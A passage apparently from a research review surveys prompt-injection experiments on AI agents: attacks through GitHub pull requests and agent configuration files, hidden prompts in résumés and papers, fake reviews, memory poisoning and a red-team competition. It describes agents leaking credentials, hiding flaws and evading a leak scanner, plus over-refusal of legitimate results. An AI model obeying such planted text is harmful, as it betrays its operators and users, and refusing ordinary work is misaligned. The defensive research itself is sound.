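Two studies used fixed sets of attacks to measure how often attacks succeed. Isbarov and colleagues ran theirs in real GitHub workflows, while Nakibly and Babo took the 43 attacks they had found on GitHub and replayed them offline.

### The GitInject experiment

Isbarov and colleagues wrote GitInject to run their tests. For each run, the software creates a new public project on GitHub, installs an agent workflow with the secrets it needs, and opens a pull request, issue or comment that contains the attack. GitHub then starts the workflow as it would in any other project. When the agent finishes, GitInject checks the outcome and deletes the project. The researchers owned every project and paid for every run.

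Most successful attacks leave a trace that software can look for, such as a credential in a public comment. An attack that makes a code reviewer overlook a flaw leaves no such trace, so a language model judged those reviews against a written standard and the researchers checked each verdict.

Researchers tested eleven attack scenarios on five workflows: a code reviewer and a triage bot from Anthropic, a code reviewer from OpenAI, an assistant from Google, and Cline's assistant, which answers comments on issues. Not every attack suits every workflow, so they tried 23 combinations, of which 15 worked against at least one model. Attempts to run up the owner's bill worked on all four workflows where they were tried, and attempts to make a reviewer miss a flaw worked in five combinations out of six. Credential theft worked in five out of ten, and getting a list of the owner's private projects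 worked in one out of three.

The table gives the results for each model by the route the hostile text took. It leaves out the billing attack and Cline's assistant.

| Model | Attacks in pull request or issue text | Attacks in a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
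| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in ordinary text, but only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 also resisted the attacks in the configuration files. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model in the test, followed the instructions in both files.

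Attacks through issues, the route that matters most for a triage bot, succeeded only once. Cline's assistant listed the owner's private projects in its reply when running on GPT-4o mini, an older small model. None of the Claude or Gemini models revealed a credential or a list of private projects after reading a hostile issue.

The billing attack worked even against models that resisted every other attack. The attacker fills a pull request's description to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters and asks for a very long answer. With Claude Opus 4.7, one such pull request cost the owner $1.11 if the model complied and $0.32 if it refused. Refusals still cost money because the model has to read the text first, and the software resends the text at every step. Isbarov and colleagues project that a hundred such pull requests would cost the owner $32 to $111, a modest sum, while the attacker pays nothing.

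### Configuration files as an attack route

Coding agents look in a project's code for a file of standing instructions, which maintainers use to record the project's conventions. Anthropic's agent reads CLAUDE.md, OpenAI's reads AGENTS.md and Google's reads GEMINI.md. But a pull request can add or change any file, including these. If the workflow fetches the project with the proposed changes included, the agent's software loads the stranger's file as the operator's instructions before the agent has read anything else about the pull request and before any maintainer has accepted the file. An issue carries no files, so a bot that handles only issues is not exposed in this way.

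In one scenario, the pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw, along with a configuration file containing a note that a separate team reviewed that kind of code. Claude did not report the flaw in its review and said the code was handled appropriately. When the same pull request came without the file, Claude reported the flaw.

A second scenario targeted the key used to bill calls to Google's model. Google's software hides this key from the commands its agent runs, but a command can still recover it from the memory of the agent's program. All three Gemini models followed an instruction to do this when it was in GEMINI.md but ignored it when it was in the pull request's description.

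Isbarov and colleagues could compare the same text delivered through a configuration file and in the description in 14 cases, across the seven models that followed a configuration file. In ten of these cases, the attack worked only through the file. The wording seems to have mattered little. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, all ten rewritten versions of each of two attacks worked through the file and failed in the description.

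The file route also worked in all five runs of both attacks on GitLab, another code-hosting site, and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. On Hugging Face, credential theft through the description also worked every time, although the same text failed on the other two sites. The researchers suspect that their Hugging Face agent gave the description the same authority as the configuration file, but they did not check this.

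### Why the software shares the blame

When a model follows a stranger's configuration file, the surrounding software is more at fault than the model. The software presents the stranger's text as the operator's, and the model has no separate record of who wrote it. The model can only judge whether the instructions look suspicious, and a note assigning reviews to teams doesn't. The software could avoid the problem without any judgement by checking whether a file comes from the project's own branch or from an unmerged pull request.

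The model still matters, since Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the same files. Isbarov and colleagues don't know whether greater capability, training or the instructions around the model made the difference. According to *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026), Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as context, not enforced configuration, so its agent may disregard the file. But the version of Claude Code Action that Isbarov and colleagues tested told the model to "always read and follow" it. Maintainers write the file because they want the agent to follow it, so a model that often disregarded it would be less useful to them.

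Text can also gain authority after the agent has started. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) describes an attack in which hostile tool output causes Google's agent to write instructions into a GEMINI.md file. The software later reloads the file and treats its contents as project instructions.

Some configuration files are dangerous even if they don't influence the model. Before version 1.0.74, Claude Code Action read a settings file from the pull request and automatically enabled the outside tools listed there, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026). An attacker could use this to run code on the machine. The update restores the settings from the project's own branch before the agent starts. Google made a similar fix to Gemini CLI in April 2026. Gemini CLI used to trust the project folder automatically when it ran unattended, but now loads configuration only after the operator has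 marked the folder as trusted, according to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026).

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) covers two earlier flaws of this type in Claude Code. It argues that the exposure recurs because every current agent stores its configuration in files, but that each developer can fix it in their own product. The fixes have to keep up with new features. During Isbarov and colleagues' study, the kinds of file that can carry instructions grew from plain Markdown documents to command files and custom tools.

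### Could a stranger start these reviews?

Default settings would stop many strangers before the agent read their file. One is a write-access check, which Cline's maintainers had switched off. GitHub also withholds secrets when a pull request comes from an outsider's copy of a public project, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*. Without secrets, the workflow has no key to call the model, so Anthropic's example reviewer runs only on pull requests from the project's own branches.

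GitHub offers a second trigger for pull requests, which does supply secrets. To make this safe, GitHub fetches the project's own version of the code unless the workflow specifies another. *Security*, the guidance for Anthropic's action, warns operators not to fetch an outsider's version into the agent's main folder when using this trigger.

Isbarov and colleagues switched Google's workflow to the second trigger so that it would have its secrets. They list the ordinary trigger for Anthropic's and OpenAI's reviewers, and under that trigger the agent would normally not have its key when a stranger opens a pull request. Their results for those two reviewers are good evidence of what the agent does once it runs on a hostile pull request, but weaker evidence that any stranger could make it run in a project with default settings.

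### Why simulated tests missed most of the attacks

Researchers usually test agents in simulations, where a program imitates each tool and returns invented results. Isbarov and colleagues rebuilt a set of their GitInject attacks in three widely used simulated tests, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, and compared the outcomes in 69 cases that every system could handle. In GitInject's live runs, 14 of these attacks worked and 55 failed.

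AgentDojo missed ten of the 14 attacks that worked (71%), and the other two simulations missed all 14. Suppose an attack tells the agent to read the credential that a standard setup step leaves in a file. On a real machine, the command returns a working credential. The simulated machine has no such file, so the command returns nothing and the simulation records a failed attack, even though the model did what the attacker asked.

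The attack succeeded in AgentDojo in eight of the 55 cases where it failed in the live workflow. AgentDojo lacked, for example, the protections that hide secrets from the agent's commands or block connections to outside servers.

The overall agreement figures are misleading. InjecAgent and ToolEmu agreed with the live results in 80% of cases, compared with 74% for AgentDojo, but they did so by predicting failure every time.

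The 71% and 100% miss rates are weak evidence of how simulations perform in general. Isbarov and colleagues compared them on ten tasks, six of which depended on something that exists only on a live GitHub machine. A set with fewer such tasks would have produced lower miss rates. The researchers accept that a simulation could include these details, and that the three tests were never designed for this setting.

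Live testing also ruled out an attack that had looked serious. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate ideas, one of which was to hide instructions in the error message of a failing test, for an agent that repairs failed builds. The attack worked in all five runs from the project owner's account, and the agent moved an official release label onto unreviewed code. But when a pull request comes from an outsider's copy of the repository, GitHub leaves out a piece of data that the workflow checks for, so the workflow never started when the attack was tried from an outsider's account.

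### What the countermeasures achieved

Isbarov and colleagues then tried several defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. To measure how much the defences impaired ordinary reviewing, they also gave the reviewers five harmless tasks, such as spotting a real vulnerability or a gap in the tests.

| Defence | Usefulness (out of 5) | Attacks that still worked (out of 9) | Which ones |
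|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | All |
| Don't save the project's credential on the machine | 5 | 6 | Four that manipulate the review, theft of Google's model key, the billing attack |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 | Four that manipulate the review, the billing attack |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 4 | 3 | Two in the pull request's text, the billing attack |
| Author gate | 4 | 0 | None |
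| Advice only: the agent can't merge changes | 4 | 9 | All |
| The first three defences together | 4 | 2 | Manipulating the review through the pull request's text, the billing attack |
| The first three plus the author gate | 3 | 0 | None |

Not saving the credential takes one extra line in the workflow file and had no downside in these tests. It stops three thefts because the file the attacker tries to read no longer contains the credential. Google's model key is stored elsewhere, so the attack on it still works. Isbarov and colleagues recommend this change for every project, whether or not it uses an agent.

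Taking away shell commands stops all four credential thefts but also blocks a harmless task that needed the shell. It does not prevent manipulated reviews, because the attacker succeeds when the reviewer fails to mention something, which requires no tools. It does not prevent the billing attack either, because the owner pays for what the model reads and writes regardless of which tools it has.

Removing Markdown files blocks all six attacks that rely on a configuration file. But it also hides genuine changes to the project's documentation from the reviewer, and it would miss instructions in other kinds of file. This defence and the tool restriction each made one harmless task fail. Using both together also made only one fail, so it was presumably the same task.

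The author gate stopped all nine attacks because they came from accounts outside the trusted list, so the agent never started. That result depends on the choice of attacks. The gate would not help against a hostile configuration file that a maintainer had already accepted, or against an attacker with a trusted account. The score of 4 out of 5 also understates the drawback for a project that wants automatic reviews for outside contributors, since none of them would get one.

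The advice-only setting prevents an agent from merging hostile code by itself, but all nine attacks still count as successes because none of them needed a merge. The agent could still publish a credential or overlook a flaw, and a maintainer who trusted the review might then merge the code by hand.

Isbarov and colleagues recommend combining the first three defences for projects that accept outside contributions. These defences leave two attacks unaddressed, so controlling the workflow is not enough on its own. In one of them, a lie in the pull request's description persuades the reviewer to overlook a flaw. Only the model's own resistance or a human reader can catch that lie.

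### Replaying the attacks found on GitHub

Researchers wrote the GitInject attacks. Nakibly and Babo instead tested their 43 attacks, which real attackers had written, on five models: Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. They set up each model as the kind of agent the attacker had targeted, with a short set of typical instructions and four mock tools. They recorded which tools the model tried to call in a single response, but didn't execute the calls.

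Four of the models never did what the attacker wanted. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, complied with eight of the 43 attacks (19%), one of them only partly. Luna ignored all 11 of the identical bait issues, so excluding those, it complied with eight of 32 attacks (25%).

Seven of Luna's eight failures occurred when it was acting as a triage agent. It gave the forged verdict or label in four of the eight attacks designed to elicit one, and complied with four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. In one of those four, it tried to send details of its machine to the attacker's server. These results matter because operators have good reason to choose a small, cheap model for a bot that runs on every new issue.

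The larger Claude models often resisted by returning no answer, Opus in 22 of the 43 cases and Sonnet in 16. This stops the attack but leaves the issue unlabelled. If a bot reads several issues in one run, as GitHub Next's does, one hostile issue might leave the others unlabelled too. Haiku and Sonnet frequently did better, completing the task and pointing out the injection.

When Nakibly and Babo removed HTML comments from the same 43 items, no model complied. Their method guaranteed this result, though they present it as evidence that such a filter works. All 43 attacks were in HTML comments, and the researchers counted an action as compliance only if the model did not also take it once the comments were removed. Such a filter is still worth having against this kind of attack, and according to *Security*, Anthropic's action already includes one. It would not stop attacks in visible text,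 like the one on Cline's bot.

### What five runs can show

All five runs of each attack on GitHub had the same outcome, but five failures are still weak evidence of safety. The researchers calculated that five failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 43.4%. An attack with that rate would fail five times in a row about 6% of the time.

It is unlikely that many of the failed attacks had success rates around 40%. Isbarov and colleagues tested more than 50 pairings of an attack and a model on GitHub, and none gave a mixed result. Most pairings with a 40% success rate would have shown both successes and failures. The failed attacks could still have had success rates of around 1%, since an attack with that rate would fail all five runs 95% of the time.

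The replay has similar limits. None of the 43 attempts succeeded, but that is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%, even if the attacks are treated as independent, which the 11 identical ones clearly are not. Each model also responded only once to each item, so Nakibly and Babo could judge multi-step attacks only by their first step.

Both studies also used fixed texts, so they don't cover an attacker who rewrites a message until it works. The results will also become outdated. Isbarov and colleagues reported their attacks to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before publishing, and warn that any of the companies may have changed its software since. A fix could stop an attack that worked in the tests, and a new type of configuration file could give attackers another route.

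### Why demonstrations succeed when replays fail

The replay's low success rate seems to conflict with the earlier demonstrations against major companies' agents. Selective publication explains part of the difference, and differences between the models tested may explain another part. Khan tested his attack on Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, while the replay used newer Claude models.

Researchers can also study their target and try repeatedly, unlike someone who posts one hidden comment and leaves. Microsoft (2026) describes how its team found the flaw in Claude Code Action's file-reading tool. The team first had an AI model probe the agent from outside for an hour, which found nothing useful. They then gave the model the agent's source code, directed its search and tested variations until they found the flaw. Finally, they worded their request so that the agent would alter the stolen key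 before printing it, which avoided both a refusal and detection by GitHub's scanner for leaked keys.

The replay also left out the part of the system that Microsoft's team exploited, because its imitation tools had no real file to open and no gap between two protections. Nakibly and Babo did not test configuration files either, the route that worked against most of the models in GitInject. A model can therefore do well in the replay and still run inside software that a determined attacker can breach.

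Microsoft also found a case in which it believes an attacker was testing which texts work before using them elsewhere. The attacker used a copy of a large open-source documentation project, where a bot that answered new issues could also propose code changes. An issue written as an ordinary feature request got the bot to propose a page containing hidden malicious code. A text selected this way is much more likely to succeed than a typical one of the 43.

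## Experiments on agents that judge résumés, reviews and posts

Some agents only make judgements, such as scoring applicants, recommending products or reviewing research papers. They are open to judgement manipulation because the people they judge often write the text the agents read. If the manipulation succeeds, the wrong applicant gets the interview, or a customer books with a fraudulent company.

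A high score for a mediocre applicant looks like any other score, so a single judgment rarely reveals manipulation. Researchers can measure the effect by giving a model the same material with and without the added text and comparing its answers.

### One added sentence in a résumé

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini an advertisement for an IT support job and ten invented résumés, and asked each model to rank the applicants. They then added one sentence to one résumé and measured how many places it rose. They ran each test 100 times, shuffling the résumés each time.

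One version of the sentence stated that the candidate was exceptionally well qualified. The other told the model to rate the candidate above everyone else, whatever the résumé contained. Neither version listed an actual qualification. In some tests, all ten applicants had five years of experience, the minimum for the job. In others, half had ten years and half had five.

| Applicant with the added sentence | DeepSeek: statement | DeepSeek: command | GPT-4o-mini: statement | GPT-4o-mini: command |
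|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pool | 4.2 places | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Mixed pool, ten years' experience | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Mixed pool, five years' experience | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

In the equal pool, DeepSeek's gains are close to the maximum. An applicant's average rank among ten equals is 5.5, so one who always came first after adding the sentence would gain 4.5 places on average. GPT-4o-mini's average gain of 0.6 places is harder to interpret, because Baxi and colleagues report that the résumé rose in only 7.4% of those runs. It would have had to rise more than eight places on average in each of them.

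Suppose the model ranks the mixed pool by experience alone. The applicants with ten years take places one to five, and the others take places six to ten, averaging eighth. An applicant in eighth place who adds the command rises 6.5 places on average, to between first and second. The résumé rose in 93% of those runs, and 6.5 divided by 0.93 is about seven, the distance from eighth place to first, so the command apparently put the applicant at the top when it worked. If the employer interviews the top three, the more experienced applicant who was third drops to fourth and loses the interview.

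The advantage disappears when everyone does it. If *k* of ten equal applicants add the sentence and the model puts all of them first, they share places 1 to *k*. Their average gain is 5.5 − (*k* + 1)/2, or (10 − *k*)/2, which is 4.5 places for one applicant, 2.5 for each of five and nothing for ten. Baxi and colleagues measured a similar decline. DeepSeek's success rate approached zero once about eight applicants in ten had added the text. By the same arithmetic, one honest applicant among nine manipulators would fall 4.5 places. Real applicant pools are far from that level of manipulation, since only about 1% of the résumés that Zhang and colleagues examined contained hidden text meant to influence screening.

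These effects may be larger or smaller in real hiring. The experiment used one job and near-identical résumés, and real applicants differ in many more ways than years of experience. Neither model is current, and no one seems to have published a repeat with newer ones. The best evidence about newer models comes from experiments on product and service recommendations.

### Hidden prompts in papers sent for review

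Academic peer review provides a real case of this kind of manipulation. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had used white or tiny text to hide instructions to AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, where scientists post papers before publication. The papers were mostly in computer science, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* reports that the lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries.

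In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) searched for such phrases and found 18 papers with them. Ten contained a demand for a positive review, three contained an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained a detailed outline of the review for the model to write, with impressive strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Eighteen is a minimum, because authors can add a prompt to the version they submit to a journal and leave it out of the public one.

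One author planned to withdraw a paper, while another defended the prompts as a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because every prompt favoured the author. He argues that a real trap would expose the reviewer without improving the verdict, for example by telling the AI to review a completely different paper.

The simplest prompts probably achieved little. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a test of one that told the model not to list negatives, but the model listed them anyway. The review was favourable, but the model also rated the paper very highly without the prompt. In Lin's own test, hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

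More carefully worded hidden prompts seem to work better. A literature review in *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted peer review, describes an experiment with 26 rejected conference papers and four commercial models, in which well-crafted hidden prompts reliably changed the tone of the reviews. Rejected papers make a better test because the model has more room to raise its opinion of them. Lin also cites an earlier experiment in which manipulation raised the average review score from 5.34 to 7.99.

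The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that the organisers of the 40th NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, have since used the technique themselves. They hid prompts in submitted papers that instructed a model to include telltale phrases in its review. This caught reviewers who used AI, but some researchers complained that it damaged trust.

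In 2025 the usual target was a reviewer who pasted a paper into a chatbot, often against the publisher's rules. Some conferences now also make AI review an official step. Lin notes that, beginning with its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence has an AI system review every submission. Submitting a paper there now triggers an AI review of text its authors wrote, although the reviews contain no scores and people still make the decisions.

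### True claims that change what an agent buys

Product sellers can influence a shopping agent without commands or lies. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much one plausible sentence is worth. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it in no more than half of trials. The sentence is worth the smallest price premium at which this happened.

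A claim that the product was a bestseller with over 10,000 customers affected GPT-4o's choices as much as a price difference of about 13%, or $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. For Claude Sonnet, the equivalent price difference was 1.8%. "Only a few left in stock" had as much effect on GPT-4o as a difference of less than 2%, even though the model almost always chose the product with that message when the prices were equal. A test that only counted choices at equal prices would therefore have overstated the effect.

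GPT-4o would also pay 22% more for a product if told that nine out of ten buyers keep it and that one in ten returns the alternative, although both statements describe the same return rate. These models are old, and the two products differed only in these sentences, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current agents behave in real shops.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of rewriting product descriptions in a mock shop that displayed eight products. One model, instructed not to invent features, rewrote a product's description to appeal to another model that was shopping. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised a phone case's share by 23.6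 points.

### Fake reviews and invented evidence

A false claim can influence a model much more than a flattering true one. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) asked models to recommend travel services, such as diving centres and taxi drivers, from a page of reviews. A quarter of the reviews were fakes that promoted an invented company. In the main version, each fake review also accused a competitor of endangering customers. None of the fake reviews contained an instruction to a model.

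Across four models, these reviews got the invented company recommended in 60.4% of cases, compared with 66.0% for prompt injection in the same position. The rate was 6.8% for fake reviews that only praised the company and 8.2% for those that accused competitors of unethical conduct. The agents usually reached the wrong answer by ruling out the competitors as unsafe, which would be sensible if the reviews were true.

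The success rate of the safety reviews varied widely between models. It was 86.5% with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 22.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The reviews also worked on commercial browser agents that read a live web page. In 20 trials each, Microsoft's Copilot in Edge and Brave's assistant chose the invented company every time, while Perplexity's Comet chose it in 60% of trials and OpenAI's Codex browser in 20%. An attacker may need only a few reviews. On a page of 120, four fakes worked 74% of the time, compared with 78% for 32 fakes.

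Zendel and colleagues then added a rule to the agent's instructions. The agent could mention a safety claim, but it could not reject a company over it until it found independent support. In a test with three models, this rule cut the attack's success rate from 68.4% to 3.6%. However, the attackers did not adapt to the rule. Someone who knew about it could post the same accusation from more accounts in more varied words. The rule could also delay a response to a real danger that only one customer has reported.

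In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models on questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced up to three of an agent's ten search results with pages promoting a particular product or service.

| What the attacker supplied | Average success rate over 13 models |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the agent | 0.3% |
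| Hidden false claims in the same places | 2.4% |
| A false claim only in the summary under a search result | 1.2% |
| One fake institutional source | 14.2% |
| Three fake sources that seem independent | 24.8% |
| A fake authority, and two other pages that cite it | 37.2% |

These models almost always ignored hidden commands but were much worse at recognising invented evidence. With Gemini 3 Flash, the attack worked 39% of the time with one "independent" source, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same institutional source made little difference.

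The 0.3% for hidden instructions in Chen's test is far below the 66.0% that Zendel and colleagues measured for injection. Three of Zendel's four models were also in Chen's test, and none of them followed a hidden instruction there, so the difference must come mostly from the set-up. Zendel's injections were visible reviews that made up a quarter of a single page, while Chen's were hidden in one search result out of ten.

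Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all 264 attacks in Chen's main test, and GPT-5.4-mini resisted all but 0.8%. But the two models behaved very differently when Chen and colleagues asked them about add-ons for the agent OpenClaw. With fake sources in the search results, GPT-5.4-mini recommended an invented add-on in all ten cases and supplied the command to install it. Sonnet rejected the fakes every time, but with honest search results it also denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons were legitimate in eight of ten cases. An agent that resists manipulation by distrusting nearly everything is not very useful.

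Attackers can also adapt to a newer model's resistance. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026) describes an attacking model that repeatedly edited a business's web page and checked how the target model ranked the business. In a single selected example, it edited the page's links to claim, without support, that the business was the top-rated in its city. When it repeated the claim too often, Claude Sonnet 5 dropped the business from its recommendations. After the attacking model removed the extra copies, Sonnet ranked the business first.

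*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither people nor machines can distinguish AI-written fake product reviews from real ones, so operators can't rely on style to identify fake reviews.

### How a false post gets into an agent's memory

A false claim can also influence an agent's decisions long after the agent reads it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, studied this in OpenClaw, whose scheduled checks are called "heartbeats". They built a private copy of Moltbook and planted posts that recommended a software version with a known security flaw, promoted a risky cryptocurrency service or cited a nonexistent research paper.

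The influence spreads in three stages:

- **Exposure:** During a heartbeat, the agent reads the post. OpenClaw ran heartbeats in the same session as the owner's conversation, so the post joined the text that the model used to answer the owner. The owner normally saw nothing unless the agent found something that needed attention.
- **Memory:** The owner later asks the agent to save what it has learned. The agent writes the false claim into its long-term notes, where it may no longer be clear that the claim came from a stranger.
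- **Behaviour:** In a new session, the software loads the notes. When the owner asks which version to install, the agent can repeat the claim as if it were its own knowledge.

The post needs to contain only a false claim, not an instruction, because the owner tells the agent to save information and later to answer a question. Training a model to ignore strangers' instructions would not solve this, since the agent is following its owner's instructions.

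Zhang and colleagues first tested the agent in the same session, straight after the heartbeat. They ran it on Claude Haiku 4.5 with five different personalities. When the post appeared to come from a moderator and every comment agreed with it, the bold personality gave a misleading answer in 61% of tests and the sceptical one in 17%. The comments had more effect than the moderator's status, and an attacker with several accounts can easily fake agreement. Web search did not reliably help, partly because the agent could choose not to use it.

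They then tested whether the claim carried over to a new session. The agent read the false post either alone or as one of 20 posts in a feed. The table shows how often the agent saved the false claim and how often it later gave a misleading answer without web search.

| What the owner asked the agent to save | False post alone: saved | Later misled | One post in 20: saved | Later misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
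| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anything interesting, as a casual hint | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| What it had learned that day | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Everything important | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Useful findings from the whole session, in a named memory file | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

The study reached its best-known figures, 91% and 76%, only with the strongest request to save and a feed with no other posts. The figures for feeds where one post in 20 was false are more realistic. With nine false posts and five personalities, each percentage represents 45 runs, so 18% is only eight misleading answers. Web search reduced the rate to 11%.

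The later question was also always about the subject of the false post. An attacker who posts at random would have to wait for an owner to ask about the software or service in the post. But one post can reach thousands of agents, so even a low success rate could mislead some of their owners.

The experiment used the 24 January 2026 version of OpenClaw. A fix proposed in February removes heartbeats from the session's record when they produce nothing to report. Zhang and colleagues argue that the underlying problem remains because the agent still processes strangers' posts in the same session as its owner's requests. They suggest running heartbeats separately and recording the source of every memory, but tested neither measure.

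### Persuasion, keyword stuffing, false information and injection

The experiments cover four ways to influence a judging agent, and each calls for a different defence.

| Method | What the writer does | Example | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Presents true facts favourably | "Nine out of ten buyers keep it" | Compare products on fixed criteria |
| Keyword stuffing | Adds terms that a screener looks for, often in hidden text | A list of skills in white text | Compare the visible page with the text the software extracts |
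| False information | Invents a fact or a source | A fake safety complaint | Look for independent evidence |
| Injection | Tells the model what to do or conclude | A hidden order to praise a paper | Train the model to ignore such orders, or filter them out |

In their résumé study, Zhang and colleagues call hidden keywords "data injection". The term makes sense if the main concern is concealment, but it is less helpful for choosing a defence, because a filter that looks for commands will miss a list of skills.

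The categories can overlap. An applicant who hides a list of skills is stuffing keywords, and also giving false information if some of the skills are invented. Some of the peer-review prompts told the model to recommend acceptance because of the paper's supposed novelty, which combines an injection with an ordinary boast.

The hardest case to defend against is the sentence that called a job candidate exceptionally well qualified. Baxi and colleagues call it an injection, but it contains no command, and many honest applicants write something similar in a cover letter. In the equal pool, it moved DeepSeek's ranking as much as the explicit command did. A screener could block the command without hurting honest applicants, but to keep this sentence from affecting the ranking, it would have to ignore applicants' opinions of themselves.

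## How well trained models and text filters resist

An operator can try to stop prompt injection by choosing a model trained to ignore strangers' instructions, or by filtering the text before the model acts on it. GitInject and the replay test measured a model's resistance with fixed texts. A public competition was a harder test because hundreds of people could revise their texts until something worked.

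### The public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a competition that the AI security company Gray Swan ran with help from AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. Each saw a conversation in which an agent was doing a harmless task, and could insert text at one point in it, such as an email, a product review or a code comment. To succeed, the text usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and give the user no hint of it in the final reply. Participants saw the agent's response to each attempt and could try again.

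The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate was 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.8% against Kimi K2, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest of the 13. But in about 12,000 attempts against Opus, participants still found an attack that worked in 13 of 37 scenarios. They found one in all 37 scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants weren't running out of attacks.

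These rates understate how often attacks would succeed against an agent that nobody is watching, because they count only attacks that were also concealed in the final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the conditions for the final reply. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts.

In other ways, the competition was easier for attackers than real life. They could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and the organisers had asked AI companies to switch off their filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. But an attacker who has read a triage bot's public workflow file would have some of the same advantages.

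More capable models weren't reliably more resistant to attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Across all the models, the relationship between capability and resistance was weak enough to be due to chance, and the company that trained a model was a better predictor of its resistance.

### Which attacks worked on other models

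Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model that anyone can download, worked on Opus. An attacker who practises on a free model may learn little about how to attack the most resistant ones, but a text that works on a resistant model will probably work on many others.

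Attacks that had succeeded against a model often failed when the researchers reran them on that model, so an attacker can sometimes gain by posting the same text twice. In GitInject, by contrast, all five runs on GitHub gave the same result.

The approaches that transferred best imitated the format of the conversation. Some texts contained fake markers that seemed to end the outside material and begin a message from the user, some contained an invented exchange in which the user had already agreed to the action, and some contained a ready-made tool request. Each of these worked in about 30% of the reruns. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a model may respond to how a passage sounds rather than to the label around it.

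One participant wrote 63 versions of a text that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. With only small changes, the text worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. One skilled person can therefore write an attack that many others could reuse.

### What companies report about newer models

AI companies usually publish their safety tests in a "system card" when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a test in which Gray Swan used 1,804 attacks from its own competitions. These were fixed texts that had worked on several models, so the attackers could not adapt them to the model under test. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

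| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

Fable 5.1 was weakest when it operated a computer through the screen, where attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time. They succeeded 0.3% of the time against coding agents and 0.0% against agents that use other tools, which is encouraging for triage bots. In about half of the coding runs, a separate safety classifier passed the task to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the coding figure reflects both models.

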